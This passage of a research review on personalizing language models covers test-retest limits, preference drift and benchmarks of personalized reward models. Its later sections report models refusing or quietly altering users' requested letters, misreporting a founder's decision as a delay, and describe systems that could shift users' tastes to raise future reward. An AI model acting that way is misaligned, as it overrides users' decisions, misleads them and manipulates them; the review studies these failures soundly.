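| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

People failed to repeat their choice on nearly a third of the pairs, even though the researchers had picked pairs with large differences. If the 75 repeats are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall agreement rate is about 57% to 78%, but it should be wider because the repeats came from only ten people. People repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones, as expected, but the difference could be due to chance. An answer of "about the same" on the repeat also counted as disagreement, so people may have reversed their choice on fewer than 32% of the pairs.

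### The ceiling on accuracy

If a person sometimes chooses differently when shown the same pair again, no model can predict all their choices. Test–retest agreement, the rate at which they repeat their earlier choice, limits how accurate even the best model can be, provided the two answers are independent and the person's preferences stay fixed.

For a given pair, let q be the probability of the person's more likely choice, which lies between 0.5 and 1. Two independent answers agree with probability

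q² + (1 − q)²

A perfect predictor always names the more likely choice and is right with probability q. If q is the same for every pair and the agreement between a person's repeated choices is 0.68, then q is 0.8.

Suppose instead that the person always makes the same choice on 36% of pairs and chooses at random on the other 64%. The agreement is still 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68, but the predictor's accuracy is now also 68%, because it gets only half of the random choices right.

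Every other mixture falls between these two. Writing x for 2q − 1, the agreement on a pair is (1 + x²)/2 and the accuracy is (1 + x)/2. Since x lies between 0 and 1, its average is at least the average of x² and at most the square root of that average. If A is the overall agreement, then

A ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ 1/2 + √(2A − 1)/2

For A = 0.68, the ceiling on accuracy is between 68% and 80%. Sampling error in A widens that range to roughly 57% to 87%. An accuracy of 65% looks poor compared with 100%, but it would be close to the best possible if the true ceiling were 68%.

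*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also trained a reward model, with one set of weights for all users, and tested it on 291 strong preferences of people outside the training set. It predicted 72.8% of them, which the paper describes as approaching the 73.9% agreement for strong preferences. But a perfect predictor would score between 73.9% and 85%, so there could still be considerable room for improvement.

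Both assumptions behind the ceiling can fail. If participants remembered their first answers and repeated them, their answers agreed more often than independent answers would have, so the true ceiling is lower. If some changed their minds during the three days, a model with information about the change could exceed the ceiling. The next section covers such changes, including those in a study of kidney allocation.

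Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, use a similar calculation to check how carefully annotators work. They suppose that an annotator judges a share η of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. Even on carefully judged pairs, the second answer is a random guess with probability δ. Agreement is then

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

An agreement of 68% means that η(1 − δ) = 0.36. This could equally describe someone who guesses carelessly on 64% of pairs and is otherwise perfectly consistent, or someone who reads every pair carefully but is undecided on 64% of them. Better instructions or pay might make the first person more consistent, but the second may have no preference on those pairs.

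Some researchers use repeated questions to decide how much weight each person's answers get. *RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) asked ten people which actions they would want from a robot in 1,800 scenarios, and had each person judge 20 of the scenarios twice. People whose two answers matched more often count for more in the overall score. This reduces the influence of random answers, but it also makes the score a weaker measure of how well a model serves people who are hard to predict.

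### Answers without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should find out whether annotators' answers reflect preferences before deciding how to learn from them. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse, in which many people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question at different times. They sort answers into four categories:

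- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but responds because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference is one that the person forms on the spot from whatever stands out at the time.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a confusing scale or an annotator who didn't read the response.
- A genuine preference reflects the person's own values or tastes, though it may not be firm.

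Some participants in the PRISM dataset rated exactly the same response to the same prompt more than once. In 44 cases, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Researchers classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine preference that was not yet settled.

One participant rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, which Ghafouri and colleagues call a non-attitude. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers call this a constructed preference, because the answer could seem balanced or evasive depending on how one looked at it. A third participant gave 47 and then 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt, which suggests they hadn't read it the first time.

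These cases don't show how common each category is, since the researchers examined only inconsistent ratings. The classification also depends on their own judgment of whether anybody could plausibly care about the content. They put all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges under non-attitudes, largely because of how they defined the category. A changed rating also may not change a choice. If the participant's rating for a rival answer about Kanye West had also fallen by 33 points, the result of comparing the two would have been the same.

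### Wording and harm ratings

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they judged to be the same request in different words. A person's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In four other pairs, the researchers judged one prompt clearly worse, but people rated the milder one more than 15 points higher 7.9% of the time.

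Some of this may be disagreement about what the prompts mean. The averages for the two reactor prompts differed by 15 points, so annotators in general may have seen a difference that the researchers did not.

They then measured each annotator's inconsistency by comparing how much their ratings varied within a topic, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across randomly chosen prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, so the effect of inconsistency did not average out as random noise would. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority vote of small groups on 18.6% of prompts.

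The 18.6% figure appears to add two separate results together. According to an appendix, verdicts change on 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms when only the more consistent annotators vote, and on 11 when only the less consistent ones do. Filtering out inconsistent annotators alone would change about 11% of verdicts. The measure of inconsistency is also debatable, because prompts on one topic can differ greatly in severity. An annotator who distinguishes carefully between them will have more varied ratings than one who gives them all 90.

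### Whether variable answers are worth learning from

An obvious reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that standard models already allow for variation in a person's choices. In a random-utility model such as Bradley–Terry, a person who picks a over b 75% of the time has a weak preference for a, with a score gap of about 1.1. Learning from that person's answers is reasonable, because showing a will please them more often than showing b. If they have no preference, their answers will split evenly and the gap will be near zero. More elaborate models can also estimate how noisy each person's choices are.

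Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, whose variation reflects considerations the person actually weighs. They object that a random-utility model treats two other kinds of variation the same way. One comes from people with non-attitudes, who have no preference to reveal. The other depends on features that a model should not learn, such as the wording of a question or the order of the responses.

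The objection about order and wording seems the stronger of the two. If Marek tends to pick whichever response appears on the left, random placement cancels out the effect only over many comparisons. If one kind of response usually appears on the left, the model will learn a preference for that kind that he doesn't have. Non-attitudes are less of a problem when data are plentiful, because random choices only pull the estimated weights toward zero. But with only 10 or 20 choices, a run of random ones can easily look like a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting answers by consistency produces a better reward model.

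Repeating a question may not reveal that a user has misunderstood it. A user might take "better" to mean "more informative" when the developers meant "the one you would rather receive". They would answer consistently, and the model would learn which responses they find more informative instead of which they prefer.

Excluding unreliable answers is also more drastic for one user than for a crowd. A developer who drops an inconsistent annotator from a pool of 100 still has 99, but a system that drops Marek's choices has only other people's preferences to go on. To decide whether to drop them, the system would have to ask him some questions twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, about as many comparisons as a typical PRISM participant supplied in total. Even with 20 repeats, an observed agreement of 68% would have a standard error of about ten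 percentage points.

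## What happens when a person's preferences change?

Suppose Ana has always picked long responses, but in March she starts a demanding job and from then on mostly picks short ones. By summer, her log contains about as many long choices as short ones, and a model fitted to the whole log would estimate that she has no preference about length. Researchers call a lasting change like hers preference drift. Someone who picked at random all year could have a log with the same totals. The system should stop relying on Ana's choices from before March, but for the person who picks at random, it should average over as many choices as it can get.

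### Telling drift from noise

Repeated questions can separate the two cases if some repeats come close together and others far apart. Suppose Ana picks the long response to a particular prompt with probability p_1 in February and p_2 in June, and each answer is independent of the others. Two answers from different months disagree with probability

p_1(1 − p_2) + p_2(1 − p_1)

Two answers from the same month disagree with probability 2p_1(1 − p_1) in February and 2p_2(1 − p_2) in June. Subtracting the average of these two from the expression above leaves

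extra disagreement = (p_1 − p_2)²

If Ana's preference hasn't changed, her answers disagree as often between months as within a month, however erratic they are. If her probability of choosing one of the two options falls from 80% to 40%, her answers disagree on average 40% of the time within a month and 56% of the time between months.

Smaller changes are much harder to detect. Suppose the probability that a user picks one option over another falls from 80% to 60%. Two answers to the same question would differ 40% of the time, on average, if both came before the change or both came after it, and 44% of the time if one came before and one after. It would take about 1,200 repeats of each kind to bring the standard error of that difference down to two percentage points. Researchers can collect that many answers from a large group, but not from one user.

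Ana's preferences can seem to have drifted when they haven't, because she is more likely to remember and repeat an answer from ten minutes ago than one from February. Temporary circumstances can also look like drift. If she is busy on some days and not on others, her answers from different days will disagree more than her answers from the same day. But that disagreement will be no higher after two months than after a few days, whereas drift keeps increasing it, so a good test repeats questions after several different lengths of time.

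### Repeated choices about kidneys

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight listed features, including the years of life to be gained, the number of dependents, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five planned sessions, spaced about two days apart on average. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six comparisons came up twice in every session, with the features and patients in a new order each time so that people would not recognize them.

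On average, participants departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven features favored one patient and only one favored the other. They were less consistent on comparisons that appeared difficult by their own standards, and when their choices depended on many features.

The design suits the test described above, but Keswani and colleagues don't report disagreement within and between sessions separately. To look for drift, they fitted a small logistic model to each session's answers and measured how often two sessions' models predicted the same choice, beyond chance. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, though only weakly (a rank correlation of −0.12). Random answers would lower agreement equally at any gap, so the decline suggests some real change. Five sessions took about eight days, so the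 change may come as much from practice with the task as from new moral views.

Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median on each measure and found different patterns of change:

| Repeated answers | Session models | Participants | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started out using more features |
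| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and kept changing their importance |

Erratic answers could produce much of the pattern in the last group, which looks like the clearest case of drift. Models fitted to different sets of 60 erratic answers will have different weights, even if the person's preferences never change. These participants also answered faster than the third group, which may mean they thought less about each choice.

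A rise in prediction error over time is better evidence that preferences have changed. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones. In three of four cases, its error rate for the last group rose with the number of questions since training. Noise alone would have made the error rate high without making it rise.

The instability also made people harder to predict overall. Models trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the last group than for the first. For a GPT-2 model trained on everyone's choices together, the gap was 5 points, but it made more errors in every group. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because inconsistent answers lower the highest accuracy any model can reach.

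The participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions about organs. Preferences about written responses may be more stable or less stable than those decisions, and they probably change more over months than over a week.

### How much of the past to use

A recency window is the simplest remedy. It fits the user weights only to choices from the last W months. A short window leaves few choices to learn from, while a long one includes outdated ones. Roughly,

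error ≈ d/(nW) + (vW)²

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons a month, and v is how far the user's weights move in a month. The term d/(nW) is the uncertainty from having few comparisons. The term (vW)² is the error from old ones, since the oldest comparison in the window reflects weights that have since moved by vW. The error is smallest at

W = (d / (2nv²))^(1/3)

With five features, this gives:

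| Comparisons a month | Drift a month | Best window | Comparisons in the window | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.8 months | 18 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 3.1 months | 6 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1.2 months | 12 | 0.65 |

A user who makes two comparisons a month needs a longer window than one who makes ten, so the system detects a change in that user's taste more slowly. Even with the longer window, the error is almost three times as large, because the system has only six comparisons to estimate five weights.

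The formula leaves out constants, such as how much information a typical comparison provides, so the figures in months are only illustrative. They aren't very sensitive to those constants, though, because of the cube root. If comparisons were eight times as noisy, the best window would only double. A larger problem is that v is unknown. The system could try several windows and keep the one that best predicts the user's latest choices, but with only six choices, it would often pick the wrong one.

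Discounting replaces the sharp cutoff with a gradual one. It multiplies each comparison's loss by γ^a, where a is the comparison's age in months and γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.5, a choice from three months ago counts an eighth as much as one from today. Keswani and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Son and colleagues that also gives recent choices more weight. They point out that such methods suit people whose preferences have really changed, while random answers require methods that tolerate noise. If a person's answers are erratic, discounting the older ones only throws away data.

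Windows and discounting also discard old evidence about every preference at the same rate. If Ana's taste in length changed in March but she has always wanted sources, dropping last year's choices removes good evidence about sources. *PEARL* (2026) introduces a method for such partial changes. The method resumes exploring only along the dimensions where its predictions have started to fail, and stops once they improve. In tests that artificially flipped PRISM participants' preferences, it adapted more slowly to people with moderate preferences than to people with extreme ones, because moderate users' ratings varied less and each rating therefore provided less information. A short log of past choices also slows adaptation.

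A system may also have to decide whether a change is meant to last. Ana might want short answers only until a deadline. In *CAPTURE* (2026), a small language model reads each event in a user's history and records any preference it expresses, whether the preference applies everywhere or only to one subject, and whether it is permanent or tied to the situation. About seven in ten events express no preference, so training also rewards the model for recording nothing in those cases. Pairwise comparisons don't show how widely a preference applies or whether it is permanent.

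### Updating after every interaction

Online methods adjust their estimate after each piece of feedback instead of refitting it to a stored log. Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, use one to personalize summaries of product reviews. The system describes a shopper by weights on aspects of a product, such as scent or packaging, that add up to one. After the shopper rates a summary, each weight changes as follows:

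w_k ← w_k · exp(η · f · z_k), rescaled so that the weights add up to one

Here f is the rating minus the shopper's recent average, z_k is the share of the summary's evidence about aspect k, and η is the step size. Suppose a shopper's weights on scent and packaging are both 0.5, and the shopper rates a summary that is 80% about scent 0.3 above their recent average. With η = 1, the weights become 0.54 for scent and 0.46 for packaging.

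Roy and colleagues simulated a shopper whose interest moved gradually from one aspect to another. The system's estimate lagged behind the change, but it recovered better when the system chose its evidence partly at random. Without that randomness, the system kept showing evidence on the old interest, so it got little feedback about the new one. Roy and colleagues also proved a limit on the method's accumulated loss compared with a system that always knew the shopper's true weights. This limit grows with the total distance the weights move. The method's step size shrinks over time, which steadies the estimate when tastes are fixed but slows the response to a late change. Their study with 61 people tested whether the aspects made sense and whether tailored summaries were useful, but it didn't test whether the system could follow a change.

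Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users*, train a model to rewrite its profile of the user at every turn of a conversation. Their method, RLPA, rewards the model when the profile matches the user's true attributes and when the response suits the profile. In one test, the simulated user's profile changed at turn 6. The RLPA model scored 70 out of 100 for fitting the user on that turn and 82 by turn 9. A model trained with direct preference optimization fell from 72 to 26 and recovered little. However, in another test, that kind of model got worse after about turn 5 even though the profile stayed the same, so the profile change may not explain the whole drop.

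Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, learn from what the user writes next. In their method, SDPO, the language model first responds as usual. Once the user has replied, it computes the probability of each token of its own response again, this time with the user's reply in the input:

A_i = log π(y_i | x, reply, earlier tokens) − log π(y_i | x, earlier tokens)

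Training makes tokens with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no answer, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. The complaint makes the extra words less probable in hindsight, so the model learns to leave them out. An unrelated reply, such as a request to multiply 27 by 4, barely changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

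After 50 interactions with a simulated user who wanted concise, casual summaries, the trained model beat the original more than 85% of the time. When the researchers flipped the preference after 250 interactions, the model quickly reversed what it had learned. In another run, they introduced three compatible preferences one after another, and the model learned each one without losing the earlier ones. But SDPO changes the model's weights, so each user would need a separate version of the model.

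All three tests of adaptation used simulated users, and none of the methods learned from pairwise comparisons. The sudden flips are easier to detect than most real changes, because every reply after the flip contradicts what the model has learned. Real tastes may change gradually, or in only a few situations.

### When a model holds on to the old preference

A model that is given a user's history in its input, as in in-context learning, can still follow an earlier preference even when the history includes an update. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user first prefers to learn visually, later prefers reading, and then mentions that "visual" was an earlier choice and no longer applies. When asked for the current preference, the model Qwen2.5-7B answers "visual".

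They moved such a reminder closer to the question, without changing its wording, to see whether position mattered. The share of answers that gave an old preference rose from 14.8% to 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, while GPT-4o gave none in either position. But after 256 old values of the same variable, GPT-4o gave an old one in 32 of 36 tests, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini got all 36 right. Newer models still made mistakes on histories more complicated than those of most people's preferences. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered only 18 of 40 questions about the state of warehouse and software logs after 2,048 operations, although it got all 40 right when it saw the final state directly.

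Guo and colleagues found that the model usually still had the new information. When Qwen answered with an old preference, a simple classifier reading its internal state assigned the current one an average probability of 85%. The fault was in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of the text. In these failures, a larger share of attention went to the old values. Redirecting it toward the current value corrected most of the errors without retraining. When a preference has clearly changed, a developer could also remove the old version from the input.

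This doesn't work if the user never announces the change. A person who takes up marathon running may want different recipes without telling the assistant. Li et al. (2026) built the benchmark HorizonBench around such cases. It has 4,245 test items about 360 simulated users, and over six months, events in these users' lives change the preferences they stated earlier. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) varies how openly its simulated users signal a change. An earlier benchmark, *Know Me, Respond to Me*, covers more than 180 simulated histories of up to 60 sessions each, and the models tested on it often failed to recognize how a user's profile had changed.

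### When history overrides a current request

In the cases so far, the model gets the current preference wrong. A model can also process a new request correctly but resist it because it doesn't fit the user's history. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested this with six models. Over ten rounds, a simulated executive discussed the earlier removal of an employee named Alex, then asked for a letter that went against the direction of the conversation. For example, an executive who had repeatedly defended the removal asked for a letter offering to reinstate Alex.

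GPT-5.5 wrote the letter in all 45 runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in only 4, usually asking the executive to explain or reconsider first. Without the earlier conversation, all five models tested, including Claude, wrote every letter. Of the 197 letters that the six models wrote, 36% had changes that nobody had asked for, such as added apologies. In a second scenario, a founder decided to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses reported the decision faithfully, while 36 announced a pause or delay instead.

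The executive gave no reason for the reversal, so asking about it was not absurd, and a human assistant might well have asked too. Changing the decision in the letter is harder to defend, because the user may not notice.

Yang then tested how such responses affect people, using an assistant with scripted replies instead of a live model. The 360 participants wrote a letter with the assistant in support of a startup investment, then learned that a major investor had pulled out. They all chose to withdraw and asked for a cancellation letter. One group got a letter that only suspended the investment, with no note pointing out the difference. Of the 60 people in that group, 45 sent it, including 11 who later said they wanted to cancel. They rated the assistant no more likely to have questioned their decision than did people whose assistant had complied.

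When the assistant openly resisted, only 47% to 60% of participants sent a letter, compared with 88% when it complied, but every letter they sent was a cancellation. Participants could request changes to the final letter but couldn't edit it themselves, and no real money was at stake. People might read more carefully before sending a letter about their own savings.

### Systems that change what people want

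The suspension letter seems to have affected people's intentions as well as their actions. At the end, 70% of those who received it said they wanted to suspend the investment, compared with 43% of those whose assistant complied. Yang asked only after they had acted, so some may have adjusted their stated wishes to match what they had sent. Either way, a system that learned from those final answers would treat suspension as the right choice.

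Carroll and colleagues (2024) address the general problem of changing preferences in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. According to Keswani and colleagues, the paper's simulations show that a fixed reward model can go wrong when preferences shift, for example by leading to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what people want. But a reward model that follows shifting preferences creates a different problem if the system can cause those shifts.

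Suppose Marek likes short answers, which score 1 for him, and dislikes lists, which score 0.2. If he saw ten lists in a row, he would get used to them, and from then on lists would score 2 and short answers 0.5. A system that always picks the response with the highest score right now will give him short answers and never change his taste. A system that plans for the highest total over 100 responses has a reason to give him lists:

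| Scores according to | 100 short answers | 100 lists |
|---|---|---|
| His taste at the time of each response | 100 | 182 |
| His original taste | 100 | 20 |
| The taste that lists would give him | 50 | 200 |

The system doesn't have to intend to manipulate him, only to learn that lists lead to higher scores later on. Zhao and colleagues' training also maximizes the total reward over a conversation, but their simulated users had fixed profiles, so the model couldn't learn this.

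The advantage of lists in the first row also depends on the zero point of the scores, which pairwise comparisons can't determine. Subtracting 2 from both scores under Marek's new taste would fit his choices just as well, but the total for lists would drop from 182 to 2. His choices show what he prefers under each taste, but they can't show whether he is better off with one taste than the other.

A system that doesn't plan ahead can still shape preferences by accident. If it shows Marek only short answers because he picked them last year, he has little chance to discover that he would now enjoy something longer, and the old estimate will still look correct based on his log.

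### Which preference should count

Even if a system could track every change in a person's preferences, someone would still have to decide which preferences it should follow. One answer is the latest ones, because Ana has to read the responses now and knows about her new job, which she didn't in February. Yang takes this view of instructions, arguing that an assistant may use the user's history to check whether a change is intentional but should follow a permissible current instruction even if the instruction doesn't fit the history.

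There is more reason to follow an earlier preference over a later one when the person meant the earlier one to be binding. In one of the public reports that Yang collected, a programmer who wanted to learn how to structure a project told an assistant at the start not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete piece of code, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. In Yang's view, this differs from the other cases because the programmer had set the rule, whereas the other assistants enforced their own interpretation of the user.

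A person's latest choices may also be a worse guide to their preferences than their earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues found that many participants came to rely on fewer features, possibly because they were tired and wanted to finish, or because making the choices helped them work out what mattered. The earlier, more careful choices are the better guide in the first case, and the later ones in the second. Keswani and colleagues also raise the possibility of averaging the earlier and later preferences. For someone like Ana, that would mean medium-length responses, which may not be what she wanted at either time.

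A third candidate is the preference the person would have after careful reflection, with the relevant information and without pressure. It excludes choices made out of fatigue and tastes that a system has manipulated, without automatically favoring the past or the present. But nobody can observe it directly. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone, even when collected over time, don't reveal why a person changed, and they recommend asking for reasons. But the reasons people give can differ from how they choose. The participants with the steadiest answers relied on few features, yet they named more features as important. A system that acts on its guess about what Ana would want on reflection could also send letters she didn't ask for.

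The system could ask her which preference she stands by, but asking also has a drawback. In one of Yang's conditions, the assistant asked permission before giving its opinion, and only 61% of participants sent the letter, compared with 88% when it complied at once. Some of those who didn't send it may have had good reasons, so the lower rate isn't entirely bad. A question about the length of an answer is hardly worth the interruption, since Ana can ask for a longer answer. Asking is more worthwhile when a system is learning how somebody would allocate kidneys, because a patient can't undo the result of following the wrong preference.

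## Do personalized models serve their users better in tests?

Personalization can help only to the extent that people want different things from a language model. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used votes from Chatbot Arena to rank 20 models separately for each of the 115 users with at least 25 votes, then compared each ranking with the overall one. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relation. The average was 0.43 with Elo ratings, which adjust both models' scores after every vote, and 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model. They conclude that an overall leaderboard misleads most users about which model suits them.

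Few votes per user would lower these correlations even if everyone had the same taste. The average user asked 59 questions, so each model took part in about six of that user's comparisons. If all users had the same taste and the better of two typical models won two-thirds of the time, a ranking from 59 votes would correlate with the overall ranking at roughly 0.6, and a ranking from 25 votes at roughly 0.4. An average of 0.43 is therefore weak evidence that people's tastes differ. The 0.04 probably reflects the fitting procedure, since the same votes produced both numbers. Without a prior, the Bradley–Terry model gives an infinite score to any language model that won all its comparisons, which happens easily when there are only a few.

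Some of the differences may also come from what people ask rather than what they like. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted users' Elo rankings from the topics and writing style of their prompts, with 35% less error than assuming the average ranking for everyone. But they tested this on only 18 users and chose their network's design by how well it did on the same 18.

### From ranking responses to writing them

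Most of the accuracy figures in earlier sections measure how well a reward model ranks two responses. A user benefits only if the language model writes better ones. Rezk and colleagues tested whether reward models that rank well lead the language model to write good responses. They compared PAL, LoRe, PReF, VPL and P-RLHF with global reward models and in-context learning on the same data. They also included MPU, a simple method that gives each user a separate small network.

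Besides ranking accuracy, they measured what they call policy accuracy. It uses the same held-out pairs, but scores each response as reward-guided decoding would:

s(y) = Σ [log π(v | x, text so far) + λ · r(v | x, text so far)], summed over the tokens v of response y

A pair counts as correct if the chosen response gets the higher total. Each reward model uses the λ that worked best for the training users.

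On the TL;DR data, several personalized models ranked responses better than the global model, but only LoRe also improved policy accuracy. These are the results with the largest language model, which has 1.7 billion parameters:

| Method | Ranking accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | 87.0% | – |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| MPU | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Global reward model | 73.7% | 60.3% |
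| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| No reward model | – | 64.6% |

PAL has no policy accuracy score because it doesn't support this kind of decoding. LoRe's result shows that guidance from a personalized reward model can work, at least when users differ in one simple matter of style.

Across all the methods, ranking accuracy was a poor guide to policy accuracy. Kendall's τ is 1 when two measures put the methods in the same order and −1 when they put them in opposite orders. Here it ranged from 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the language model. At 0.08, the method with the higher ranking accuracy in a pair has only a 54% chance of also having the higher policy accuracy.

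Part of the mismatch may come from how policy accuracy is defined. The guided score adds up log-probabilities, which are negative, so a longer response starts at a disadvantage. If every token has a log-probability of −1, a 25-token response starts at −25 and a 50-token one at −50. The score without a reward model averages over tokens, so it doesn't penalize length this way. Actual decoding doesn't either, because it compares candidates for the next token, not whole responses of different lengths.

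On PRISM, the global reward model ranked responses better than every personalized method. The main results use only one test pair for each of the 139 new users, because policy accuracy takes a lot of computation. Rezk and colleagues also report ranking accuracy on all of the new users' test pairs:

| Method | One pair per user | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Global reward model | 77.9% | 64.5% |
| PReF | 74.3% | 62.7% |
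| PAL | 70.7% | 62.5% |
| VPL | 68.4% | 60.3% |
| LoRe, alternating | 67.2% | 60.3% |
| LoRe | 66.0% | 56.5% |

The alternating version of LoRe updates the user weights and the shared features in turn instead of together. With 139 pairs, the standard error is about four points, so chance is unlikely to explain the global model's 13-point drop. The smaller set was probably easier. The results on all pairs are the better guide. In those results, the global model leads PReF and PAL by only about two points.

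Ranking accuracy predicted policy accuracy only weakly on PRISM too, with τ between 0.17 and 0.29. VPL had higher policy accuracy than the global model only with the two smaller language models, by at most two points, and was slightly behind with the two larger ones. Rezk and colleagues nevertheless describe VPL's result as a complete reversal, with the highest policy accuracy despite its lower ranking accuracy.

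### Why developers report larger gains on PRISM

Shenfeld and colleagues reported clear gains from PReF on PRISM, and Bose and colleagues reported a ten-point advantage for LoRe over a global model. Rezk and colleagues attribute both results to the data.

In PReF's version of PRISM, GPT-4o-mini simulated the participants' choices from descriptions of them. The training data contain 1,809 pairs of responses, each judged for exactly 50 users, or 90,450 judgments in all. Rezk and colleagues used the participants' real choices, which gave about 27,000 training comparisons with no systematic overlap between users. Success on the simulated version shows that PReF can recover the choices GPT-4o-mini generates from people's profiles, but these may differ from the choices the participants would make.

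Rezk and colleagues point to a known fault in how LoRe's released code prepares the data. The code doesn't reproduce the published PRISM results, which may be why other teams found LoRe no better than a global model.

Rezk and colleagues' own tests put both PReF and LoRe at some disadvantage, however. PReF lacked the overlap between users that its starting point needs. They also had to rewrite it to score single responses, since the original compares two complete ones. For PRISM, LoRe's developers started from a strong existing reward model, whereas Rezk and colleagues trained theirs from a 500-million-parameter language model. But a weak starting model is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Cai and colleagues used embeddings from much stronger reward models and found at most a one-point gain over a global model.

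### Comparing the output with what people wrote

Rezk and colleagues built a third dataset, Pref-LaMP, to check what the guided models write. It contains researchers' abstracts and the titles they gave them. In each comparison, the chosen response is the researcher's own title and the rejected one is the title of another paper on a similar topic. After adapting to a researcher, a method helps a language model write titles for new abstracts. The measure is ROUGE-1, which scores the overlap in words between the generated title and the real one from 0 to 100. These are the results for a language model with 7 billion parameters:

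| Method | Ranking accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | – | 45.5 |
| Global reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, alternating | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 37.6 |
| In-context learning, random examples | – | 47.4 |
| In-context learning, retrieved examples | – | 48.9 |

LoRe ranked titles far less accurately than the global model, but guiding the language model with either one produced equally good titles. At all four language model sizes, the ROUGE-1 scores for the global model, LoRe and an averaged version of MPU were within 0.05 of each other. The guidance probably changed the text very little, because such different reward models would be unlikely to produce such similar scores if they strongly affected it.

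In-context learning did best in models with 3 billion parameters or more. At 7 billion parameters, retrieving eight of the researcher's past comparisons on similar topics scored about three points higher than the best reward-guided method. At 500 million, in-context learning did slightly worse than the best reward-guided methods, so it seems to need a language model that can use examples.

The same experiment shows why researchers should not evaluate a method with the reward model that guided it. The global reward model scored the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although their ROUGE-1 was only half a point higher. GenARM, another non-personalized method, favored its own titles 99.8% of the time, although they were slightly less like the real ones. A language model can get a high score by producing text that the reward model overrates, and scoring that text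 with the same reward model can't reveal the error.

Pref-LaMP is also limited, because nobody chose between the two titles. One title belongs to the abstract and the other to a different paper, so a model can often tell them apart without knowing anything about the researcher. That probably explains the global model's 85%. The retrieved examples might also show the language model what titles look like in a particular field, rather than what this researcher likes. One way to test this is to give the model somebody else's examples and see whether its titles get worse.

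Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, ran a swap of this kind on XRec, a benchmark built from Amazon, Yelp and Google reviews. The task is to explain why a product or place suits a particular user, and the reference is an explanation in the style of that user's own review. A language model with a summary of the user in its input wrote 64 candidates, and each method selected one. The personalized methods learned from up to eight of the user's other reviews. The researchers had made comparisons from these by labeling whichever of two candidates was closer to the user's text as the chosen one. They scored the selections by ROUGE-L, which looks for words in the same order as in the reference, shown here on a scale of 0 to 100:

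| Method | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO, which reads the user's labeled examples | 26.9 | 19.6 | 17.4 |
| Small ranking network without user labels | 26.4 | 19.1 | 16.9 |
| VPL | 26.3 | 19.2 | 17.0 |
| PAL | 26.0 | 19.0 | 16.1 |
| PReF | 26.0 | 17.9 | 15.3 |
| LoRe | 25.0 | 18.0 | 15.4 |
| SynthesizeMe | 19.6 | 16.9 | 13.8 |

When Ma and colleagues gave each user another user's fitted weights or examples, the trained methods' scores changed by at most 0.08 points. Those methods had therefore learned almost entirely about reviews in general. The researchers attribute this to the summary in the input, which had already adapted all 64 candidates to the user. Fitted weights may still help when there is no such summary.

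It is also uncertain which candidate is closest to the user's writing. BLEU, another common measure of overlap, gave the highest score to the same candidate as ROUGE-L for only 17% to 28% of the XRec prompts. Even a perfect match in wording would show only that a response resembles what the person writes, which may differ from what they like to read. Marek might write long, chatty reviews but prefer short answers.

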